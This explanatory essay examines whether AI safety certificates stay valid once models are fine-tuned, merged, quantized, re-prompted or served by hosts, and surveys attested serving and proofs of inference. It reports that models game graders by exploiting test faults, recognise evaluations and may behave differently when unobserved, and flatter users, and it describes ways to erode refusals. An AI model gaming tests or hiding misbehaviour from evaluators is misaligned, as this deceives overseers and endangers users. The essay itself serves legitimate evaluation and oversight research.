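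These scores measure an ability to recognise tests when asked. They don't show how often models think about being tested when nobody asks, or whether they act on it. Researchers can get some evidence of how often this happens by reading a model's written reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described an experimental training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

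The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from two different settings. OpenAI replayed past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra continue them, while Apollo placed Astra in six scenarios designed to elicit deception or sabotage.

| Setting | Model | Share of runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| Original work by OpenAI staff | Several models | 0.76% |
| OpenAI's simulation of that work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
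| OpenAI's simulation of that work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. OpenAI's simulation gives somewhat better evidence. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol did. The test awareness that the models expressed therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record.

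Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic describes evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and not always verbalised. *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarises Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an analysis of internal activity found the model suspected a test without saying so in about 29% of transcripts.

To find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, researchers can suppress the internal activity associated with that awareness and rerun the test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, it found modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, according to a passage from its report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic concluded that the model might assist misuse more often in real use than in tests. But it also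 suggested that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the model would do the same with real users.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's test of attacks on outside software, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it was sure that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger, but AISI could not yet tell whether this was the case. AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

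### One model, three scores

A model can also game the grading instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in which it tried to measure the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks, it exploited faults in the test environment to learn about hidden tests or expected answers.

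| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the highest amounts to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the upper limit reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

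METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI, that Sol was not far ahead of other models. A certificate reporting "11.3 hours" would have been accurate under METR's usual rule but would have left out most of what METR learned.

METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR adds that a traditional evaluation before release can't show whether such a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

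### What to record about the search

Supporters of certificates can reply that evaluators can look for all these problems and list what they tried, so that a reader could judge how hard they looked. If the evaluator also tested Larch's knowledge of chemical weapons, the certificate might include these invented entries.

| Subject | Larch's entry |
|---|---|
| Access | Full weights and written reasoning, no filters |
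| Effort | Four people for two weeks |
| Fine-tuning | Score rose from 31% to 44% after training on one correct answer |
| Internal tests | Suppressing signs of test awareness left the score unchanged |
| Realism | Larch's reasoning mentioned a test in 4% of runs |
| Cheating | Counted as failure; 33% before fine-tuning if counted as success |
| Independence | The developer could correct facts but not block publication |

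The 44% figure comes from a fine-tuned copy with a different digest, so the certificate should identify that copy separately. It is still the more useful figure for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads Larch can fine-tune it too. The pharmacy's customers can't, so the 31% may be closer to what they could get from the model, unless Larch performed below its ability in the test.

The last entry matters because outside evaluators often depend on the developer's cooperation. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post on Sol. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

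Realism is harder to report than effort. The pipeline that Li and colleagues released can estimate how easily models recognise a given test, but they found that a fixed set of questions can underestimate a model's ability. OpenAI checked its simulation by asking GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real transcript from a pair. Sol picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for a perfect simulation. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic relied on trial use by its own staff and on test environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real use. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, sees this more as an admission that the usual tests had become mostly useless than as a solution.

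A detailed list of methods could also help a dishonest developer prepare for the next audit, as the red team did when it trained habits into its models to confuse the blue team. The certificate could name only the types of test, and the evaluator could keep the full protocol secret at first and publish it later, as with secret questions.

The certificate must also allow an inconclusive result. METR had three figures for Sol and trusted none of them, and Apollo did not think its results for Astra showed much either way. If the form had allowed only "pass" or "fail", both would have had to sign something they didn't believe. A developer who received an inconclusive certificate might not publish it, so the pharmacy should ask whether anyone else has tested Larch and what they found.

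## What changes between certification and use

The fourth premise is that users reach the same system the evaluator tested. Larch's evaluator tested one folder of files under one set of settings. Since then, a supplier has trained Larch further and sold the result as Larch-Rx, the nurse has downloaded a copy with rounded weights, and the host has written its own system prompt. Any of these changes could affect how often the model refuses dangerous requests. Only some of them alter the files the evaluator hashed, so a matching digest doesn't prove that the premise holds.

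### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning produces new weights with a new digest, so Larch's certificate doesn't match Larch-Rx. This is the right outcome, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data are harmless, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2023. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which also draws on later studies, reports that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety. A filter for toxic text can't prevent this, since the examples contain nothing toxic. The supplier could train on medicine leaflets in good faith and end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests than Larch.

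How much less may depend on details that the supplier would think irrelevant, such as the language of the leaflets. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained models on harmless text in various languages, then tested them on SORRY-Bench in English and in the training language. After one pass through the data, Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model, complied with many more dangerous requests for every training language except Irish, and its compliance rate often doubled. Other models reacted differently. The starkest results come from a model with an eighth of Larch's parameters, so Larch-Rx might be less affected, but nobody could tell from Larch's score.

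Studies of fine-tuning don't support a standard figure for how much it reduces safety, because they use different harmful questions and different AI judges. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites evidence that even changing the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, can shift the results substantially. To measure the effect of fine-tuning on the leaflets, someone would have to put the same requests to Larch and Larch-Rx under the same settings.

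The supplier's own quality checks are unlikely to reveal the problem. *SPQR* (2025), which presents a benchmark for image generators, reports that harmless fine-tuning often brought back harmful output while picture quality stayed the same or improved. A supplier that tested only whether Larch-Rx answered questions about medicines correctly could likewise see good results and miss the return of harmful output.

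The supplier could train an adapter and store it in a separate small file instead of changing all of Larch's weights. A common type of adapter consists of two much smaller tables, A and B, for each large table of weights W, and the model computes with W + BA in place of W. Larch's own files don't change, so their digests still match the certificate, but the model behaves like a fine-tuned one. If the supplier adds BA to W and saves the result, the model behaves practically the same but the digest is different. Whether the certificate appears to cover a change can therefore depend on how the supplier packages it.

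The signing tool would reject an adapter added to Larch's folder, because the manifest doesn't list it, but would not detect one that the host loaded from another folder. The check does little unless the host hashes everything it loads.

### Merging

People also make new models by merging existing ones, often by averaging their corresponding weights. This takes no training and little computing power. The merged model has a new digest, but a host might reasonably assume that a merge of two certified models is about as safe as the originals.

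Merged models sometimes still refuse harmful requests. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports a test of all ten pairwise merges of five Llama 2 versions, each tuned for a different task. On average, the merged models complied with 0.0% of harmful requests at both model sizes. But the parent models all came from a well-aligned original, and the requests used no tricks to get round refusals.

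When models are merged, a single misaligned one can dominate the safety behaviour of the result while the usual measures of quality barely change, according to work by Hammoud and colleagues described in *AlignMerge* (2025). Testing each model before merging is not a complete defence. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), an attacker prepared models that looked safe individually but, once merged, gave harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time, against a baseline of 1.9%. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that merged models may be more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

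Developers sometimes merge a chat model with the base model it came from, which has had no safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) gives results for two such pairs, mixed in proportions from 10% to 90%. Scores on a test of toxic writing fell as the share of the base model grew, settling near the base model's level of about 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

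The paper argues that these merges add no new risk to the community, because anyone can already download the base model. This is a good answer to concerns about what a criminal could obtain, but the pharmacy is worried about its customers. They weren't going to download a base model, and if the host quietly mixed one into Larch, they would get more toxic answers than the certificate led the pharmacy to expect.

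### Quantization and compilation

Someone rounded the weights in the nurse's copy of Larch, so its digest differs from the original's. It is hard to predict whether the rounding also made the copy refuse less. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that methods which train the model as part of the rounding tend to weaken safety. The results are inconclusive for methods that round a finished model, the kind that publishers of downloadable copies usually use. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can also strengthen a model's tendency to refuse.

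Users can't judge from a model's fluency whether it is still safe after quantization, which rounds its weights to lower precision. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a study in which quantized models returned to unsafe behaviour while their perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, remained good. It also cites vulnerabilities that stayed dormant at full precision and appeared only after the weights were rounded to 4 bits. In another study it cites, quantization restored up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had trained their models to forget.

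A host can also round the KV cache, the intermediate results a model keeps while it writes so that it doesn't have to recompute them for text it has already processed. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and rounding it lets the same machine serve more users. This doesn't change the weight files, so every digest still matches. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports the share of 320 harmful requests that several models refused at different levels of rounding.

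| Model | 16 bits (no rounding) | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |

A host could save memory by quantizing the model to 8 bits, with little effect on refusals. Quantizing it to 2 bits would eliminate most refusals, but the certificate would still verify.

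Changes in both directions also partly cancel out in the totals. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as Larch, complied with about 25 of the 209 requests it had previously refused (12%). It also refused about 61 requests that it used to answer, so total refusals rose and the model seems safer. But if one of the 25 was a request for help with a poison, that failure could matter more than the better total.

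Before running a model, a host often compiles it into instructions suited to its own chips. The downloaded files don't change, but the compiled version may do the same arithmetic in a different order or take approved shortcuts, which usually makes tiny differences to the results. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) warns that even differences this small can change a model's predictions.

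Ordinary compiler faults can also change a model's output. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes poor answers from Claude in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. According to InfoQ (2025), one was a hidden fault in the compiler for Google's TPU chips, which affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Another was a server misconfiguration that corrupted the output of three models for several days. Anthropic blamed only infrastructure, so a digest of the weights would presumably have matched throughout. Anthropic did not present the bugs as a safety failure.

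### When the digest and the behaviour disagree

Suppose the developer published Larch's weights as a pickle file. A careful host would convert it to safetensors, a format that can't run code. The weights would keep their values, so Larch would give the same answers. But the file's bytes would change, so the certificate would no longer match, even though the conversion made the service more secure. The certificate would still match if the host left the file alone and wrote an unsafe system prompt.

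| Change to Larch | Do the certified files still match? | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the same weights in another format | No | None |
| Fine-tuning | No | Often fewer refusals |
| Loading an adapter from another folder | Yes | Similar to fine-tuning |
| Merging with another model | No | From none to severe |
| Rounding the weights | No | Hard to predict |
| Rounding the KV cache | Yes | Small at 8 bits, severe at 2 bits |
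| Compiling for different chips | Yes | Usually tiny, unless the compiler has a fault |
| Changing the system prompt | Yes | Depends on the prompt |

A mismatch therefore means only that the evaluator did not test these exact files. Harmless conversions are common, so anyone who treated every mismatch as a danger would soon get used to ignoring them. The changes in the rows marked "Yes" are worse because nothing prompts anyone to look for them.

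Signed records of conversions could reduce false alarms. Software developers had a similar problem, because compiling the same source code on two machines can produce different files. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how reproducible builds solve it by producing the same output, bit for bit, whenever the source, tools and environment are the same. The builder can list the exact version of every component in a lockfile so others can recreate the conditions.

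Publishers of converted models could do much the same. A record for the nurse's copy would contain the digest of the certified Larch, the name and version of the conversion tool, the settings, any sample text the tool used to decide how to round, and the digest of the result. The nurse could hash her file and use the record to trace it back to Larch. If she doubted the publisher, someone with a larger computer could repeat the conversion and compare digests. Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of eight files once they had the missing settings, which suggests that this is practical.

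If only the model's file format changes, the record can justify carrying the certificate over, because a program can load both files and confirm that every weight is identical. If the weights have been rounded, the record shows only where the copy came from, as with the audit of a compressed model.

The evaluator would also have to test the rounded (quantized) copy. For a model of Larch's size, generating the answers costs only about 24 cents in graphics processor time, excluding grading. The evaluator could test the ten most popular quantized copies and list their digests in the certificate, but it could not keep up with everything people later make from an open model. Users of rarer copies would therefore have a record of which model their copy came from, but no test score for the copy itself.

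### The GPT-4o update

Users of a hosted model have no files to hash. They know the model by its name, which can stay the same while the weights change. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT.

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had meant to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective".

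The cause was new training that combined several adjustments OpenAI thought looked beneficial individually, including one that rewarded the model for answers to which users gave a thumbs-up. Together, the adjustments weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the sycophancy. The thumbs-up signal probably increased it further, since users tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

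On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. So within a week, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to the old weights, then new weights, then the new weights with a different system prompt, then the old weights again. During the rollout and the rollback, two customers using ChatGPT at the same time could get different versions.

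If users had been able to check a digest of the weights, they could have detected Thursday's update and confirmed the return to the old version the following week. They would not have detected Sunday's change to the system prompt, because the prompt is not part of the weights. To reveal that change, the certificate would also have needed a digest of the prompt.

A digest would not have shown that the new version of GPT-4o was worse, either. OpenAI's evaluations before launch generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the evaluation and trial results. An outside evaluator using the same tests would probably have certified the update. Identity checks would still have helped researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier,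 by showing that their results applied to a different version.

OpenAI released one update to GPT-4o without announcing it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024, each involving new training. A certificate issued for "GPT-4o" at launch would therefore have described a model that had since been replaced several times under the same name.

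### Prompts, templates, filters and tools

The weights can also stay the same while everything around them changes. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three causes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
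- On 26 March, it introduced a feature that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

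InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that neither the model's weights nor the API was affected. Customers using the same model through the API could have had none of the problems that Claude Code users reported. A certificate that named the weights would have been valid for both groups throughout.

Anthropic had tested the short-answer instruction for several weeks without seeing any decline. It found the 3% drop in the quality of programming work only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. The drop was not in safety. But if a company's own tests of its main product can miss the effect of one instruction about length, the pharmacy shouldn't assume that its host would notice a prompt that made Larch slightly more willing to discuss overdoses.

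Larch's chat template is one of the signed files, so editing it would break the signature. However, serving software often lets the host supply a different template when starting the model, which leaves the signed files unchanged. Larch learned to refuse requests that arrived in a particular format, so the 1,970 refusals in the evaluation are evidence only about the format the evaluator used. Many hosts also run a wrapper, a script that assembles the prompt and tidies up the answer. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows that tampering with wrappers and their settings files can change what users see while the weights stay intact, and that signing the whole bundle prevents this.

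Filters can make two services behave differently even when both run the same snapshot. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. A company that moved from Azure to OpenAI could keep the same model but lose the filter's protection. Adding a filter can also make a service worse, since it might block a nurse's legitimate question about a lethal dose.

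Giving a model tools can make its test result irrelevant. Larch's evaluator counted refusals in text. If the host lets Larch place orders with the pharmacy's wholesaler, a mistake can send the wrong medicine to a patient, a risk the 2,000 requests did not test.

The evaluator could include all these components in the certificate, but hosts change them often, for good reasons as well as bad. A certificate that covered every line of the system prompt might stay valid for only a few days, while one that covered only the weights would stay valid for years but leave out much of what determines the answers. A separate digest for each component would at least show which ones had changed. The pharmacy could then see that the weights and filters were the ones the evaluator tested and that the prompt was new, and decide whether the new prompt mattered for its customers.

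### Referential stability

GPT-4o lacked what Ristea and Mavroudis call referential stability. A reference is stable if everyone who uses it, throughout the period and in all the places that matter, reaches the same configuration.

In the paper's notation, i is an identifier, such as a model's name, and r is the mechanism that maps the identifier to a configuration, such as the provider's routing system. C is the context in which people want to rely on a claim, for example all European users during one year. The reference is stable if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every observation c in C. A safety claim is "bound" if its reference is stable and leads to something that still exists. Otherwise it is "unbound", which means that it may be true of the system somebody tested, but later users have no reliable way to find that system.

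Whether a reference is stable depends on its context as well as its name. Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, has references that differ in stability. A branch name is meant to move as the code develops. A tag marks a release and normally stays put, but someone can move it. A commit hash is computed from the content and can't point to anything else. The model name "Larch" is like a branch name, and a digest of the model's weights is like a commit hash.

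Uncertainty about model versions affects regulators as well as researchers. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem. If so, an inspector who tested Grok afterwards couldn't tell whether a clean result came from a repaired model or a different one.

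Many providers offer dated model names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for customers who want a fixed snapshot. Ristea and Mavroudis checked whether such a name refers to a single configuration, using a code called system_fingerprint that OpenAI's API returned with each answer. OpenAI says the code identifies the backend configuration and advises developers to treat a change in it as a sign that the system has changed.

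Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, researchers collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent requests in batches of 100 from a single US account and kept the prompt and all settings the same, so that differences in the fingerprint could come only from OpenAI's side.

| Name in the request | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o, snapshot of May 2024 | 37 | 18.8% |
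| gpt-4o, snapshot of November 2024 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o, snapshot of August 2024 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o, general name | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1, snapshot of April 2025 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1, general name | 223 | 7.2% |

Even the most stable dated model name had 37 different fingerprints in two months. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the code can't serve as a stable reference for an evaluation, which seems right. If the pharmacy had raised an alarm at every new fingerprint, the alarms would have been very frequent.

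The fingerprints don't show that OpenAI changed the models 37 or 223 times, because a different type of server or a routine software update could also change the fingerprint without noticeably affecting the answers. OpenAI doesn't publicly document exactly what the fingerprint covers. Ristea and Mavroudis say that anyone trying to recognise a model by its behaviour should treat this variation as noise, not as evidence of a new model. Their formal definition requires the same configuration every time, but they also describe a reference as unstable only when it leads to "materially different" configurations. The fingerprints can't show whether a difference is material.

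The fingerprints could sometimes help a customer tell one snapshot from another. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, 94% of that snapshot's total, which fits OpenAI's statement that the general name pointed to that snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no fingerprints with any other name. But OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer API.

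### What providers disclose

A customer who can't identify the configuration from the API might look for it in the provider's documents. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) investigated whether an outsider could trace an API response to the safety evaluation of the exact snapshot that produced it. They examined the public documents and APIs of nine companies that offer their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

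| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes safety measurements | 7 |
| Documents names that customers can use to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each general name currently points to | 2 |
| Names the snapshot it evaluated | 1, partially |
| Lets outsiders match a response to an evaluation | 0 |

Most of these companies clearly test their models. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 is more than two hundred pages long, and xAI's report on Grok 4.1 corrects an error in an earlier report. But their reports leave out the link between the tests and the service.

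OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed scores for models called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but the API offers snapshots with names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't identify which snapshot produced which score. OpenAI must know, and could have included this in a sentence or two.

Anthropic is the partial exception. It says it ran the evaluations of Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, and customers can request that snapshot by a fixed name. But for some dangerous abilities, it reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. As with AISI's tests of Astra, this is sensible if the aim is to avoid underestimating the danger, but the scores may come from snapshots that customers don't use. Customers also cannot independently confirm that a response came from the snapshot they requested.

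General names are even less reliable. DeepSeek has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024, and the name pointed to ten documented releases in nineteen months. Google says that its automatically updated names always point to the latest stable version of Gemini. Both companies tell customers that the model behind these names changes. People who use a chatbot instead of an API get less information, because none of the seven companies with a comparable chatbot says which dated snapshot is behind it at a given time.

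Requests can also go to the wrong server by accident. One of Anthropic's infrastructure bugs in 2025 was a routing error that, in its worst hour, on 31 August, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A customer who had chosen the right model name and read the right report could still have received a response from the wrong server.

Different companies can also serve different versions of a model under the same name. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosting services, Together AI, discloses how far it has rounded the weights of each model. Together AI serves gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at a stated precision of about 4 bits. Groq serves the same model without stating its precision. The pharmacy could choose between two hosts that both advertise Larch and not know that one of them had rounded it more heavily.

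One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently. Deciding whether Anthropic deserves credit for naming its snapshot takes some judgement, so another rater might have changed a few totals. The zeros are probably more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before accepting them. They stress that a low score shows a lack of public information, not misconduct.

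If the documents don't help, the pharmacy could repeat a published test on the live service. But six of the nine companies have terms that prohibit benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that might cover such a test. Cohere, which ranks highest once the scores are adjusted for questions that didn't apply, explicitly bans benchmarking. A pharmacy that only wanted to check a refusal rate might well be safe under the vaguer terms, but it would have to ask a lawyer first.

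Some of these gaps exist for reasons other than secrecy about weights. Replicate, another hosting service, identifies each version of a model by a hash of its content and keeps older versions available. An evaluator could put that hash in the certificate, and customers could request that exact version months later, even after the host had published a newer one. A hash doesn't reveal anything about the weights, so companies with secret models could do the same. Customers would still have to trust Replicate to run the version they requested.

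## How users can check that the certified system is answering

The fourth premise is that users reach the same system the evaluator tested. The nurse can check this on her own laptop. Before loading Larch, she uses the signing tool to compare its files with the signed list, which takes about a minute. She also chooses the system prompt and settings, so once the files match, little can differ from the evaluator's set-up without her knowing. She needs to repeat the check only when she loads the model again from a disk that someone else could have altered.

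The pharmacy only exchanges text with the host, which can switch models between one customer's question and the next, so evidence about Monday's answers doesn't cover Tuesday's. For a hosted model, someone therefore has to keep checking the fourth premise at runtime. The certificate provides the digest to check against, but it doesn't replace the check.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways a company hosting a model could save money without customers noticing. It could switch to a smaller model at busy times, round the weights more coarsely, skip some layers, drop the early part of a long conversation, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. Users who buy access through a reseller must also trust the reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits "shadow APIs", which sell access to models indirectly, to check whether they serve the models they claim to.

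### Attested serving

Remote attestation identifies the software that a TEE loads when it starts. But a server may load the weights afterwards, as data, in which case the attestation doesn't identify the model. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal from the similarly named design by Schnabl and colleagues, solves this in four steps:

1. The hardware measures the server software, which is open source.
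2. The server hashes the weights it loads and adds the digest to the attestation.
3. The user checks that the server is the published one, and can therefore trust the digest it reports.
4. The user compares this digest with the one in the model's certificate.

The weights can stay secret because the user sees only their digest. But the attestation identifies only the model that one server loaded, so the host could show the user that attestation while answering from another machine. To prevent this, the trusted execution environment has to sign the answers too.

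Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, describe a way to do this cheaply. At startup, the program inside the TEE creates a signing key and puts the public half into the hardware attestation. It then uses the private half to sign a record of each call to the model. In simplified form, the signature is

σ = Sign(H(d, x, y), A)

where d is the digest of the weights, x is the input, y is the output and A is an attestation from the graphics processor. KNOX runs its control software on an Intel processor and the model on an Nvidia H100, both with hardware isolation. Including A ties the answer to both chips. A signature made this way takes about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with about 4 for a new hardware attestation. KNOX hashes the weights only once per run. Doing so for every question would add about a minute to each of Larch's answers.

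The input x includes everything the model reads before it answers, so the signature also covers the system prompt, which a host may want to keep secret. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that also signs inputs and outputs together with a digest of the weights. In that system, the owner of a private prompt publishes a commitment to it. Users could then detect that the prompt had changed since the evaluation, even though they couldn't read it.

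Duddu and colleagues report that KNOX itself adds less than 1% to the running time. Using TEEs adds further overhead, which they put below 7%, citing earlier benchmarks. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues had far higher overhead, mainly because it could not use a graphics processor. If the newer figures hold for larger models, overhead is no longer a strong argument against attested serving.

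KNOX, though, is a sandbox in which regulators could watch AI agents before release, not a public service. Its designers tested it with simulated tools and models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. They say it would also work for ordinary chatbots. They exclude attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine, such as a host that owns its servers, and they accept that KNOX's guarantees depend on manufacturers fixing the flaws that allow the recently discovered attacks on memory.

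KNOX also has a gap in its software. For each task, it determines which operating-system functions an agent may use and installs filters to block the rest. The attestation covers the list of permitted functions but doesn't confirm that KNOX installed the filters. Duddu and colleagues leave that check for future work.

### A commercial service

Cohere already sells attested serving under the name Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the customer runs a small proxy program that checks the service before sending it any data. On AMD hardware, the proxy sends a fresh random number, receives signed evidence and compares the measurements in it with an approved policy. On Intel hardware, an Intel service makes the comparison and issues a token that expires within minutes. If the measurements don't match, the proxy refuses to connect.

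The proxy encrypts each request with a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the attested TEE, so if the host diverted the request to a different machine, that machine could not read it. Each response also includes an attestation certificate that the customer's software can check. Cohere says the result reflects the current state of the system "rather than a one-time check at deploy time", which suggests Cohere thinks a certificate issued before release isn't enough.

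The attestation covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the inference software, the rules for its container (the package in which it runs), and the graphics processor's firmware and driver. Cohere publishes the code in a form that others can rebuild, so customers can check for themselves what the measurements mean. The list doesn't mention the model's weights. If Cohere packs the weights into the measured software, changing them would change the measurement. If the software loads them separately, a customer could confirm that the right server was running without knowing which model it had loaded. A customer who wants to rely on a model certificate should ask Cohere how the weights are loaded.

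Song objects more broadly that attestation only moves trust from the provider to the chip maker. It also ties users to chips that support it, which according to Song excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Providers that spread their traffic over several kinds of chip could attest to only part of that traffic.

### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference doesn't depend on special hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, W, and with each answer proves that

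y = F(W, x, r)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, F is the model's calculation and r is the random seed that decides which words it picks. The provider must not choose r. Otherwise, it could generate many answers, return the one it preferred and still give a valid proof.

These proofs used to be too slow for everyday use. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388.3 seconds to prove an answer from the seven-billion-parameter model Llama 2, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model four times Larch's size, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. That proof cost about 6.4 cents at public prices, is 135 megabytes, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same tokens. The Sable figures are the developer's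 own measurements.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model. That wouldn't matter for Larch, whose weights are public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, does hide the weights. Solberg writes that on one H100 it handles about 111 tokens per second for a model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for each token. By default, though, each proof checks only one token. According to Song, proving with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the same text.

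Sable and FlashProve both prove the computation of a slightly different model from the one that providers normally run. Graphics processors usually work with floating-point numbers, which they round at each step, and the results can depend on how many requests they process together. A proof needs one exact answer, so both systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. In a test on Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Conversion lowered two other models' scores by at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

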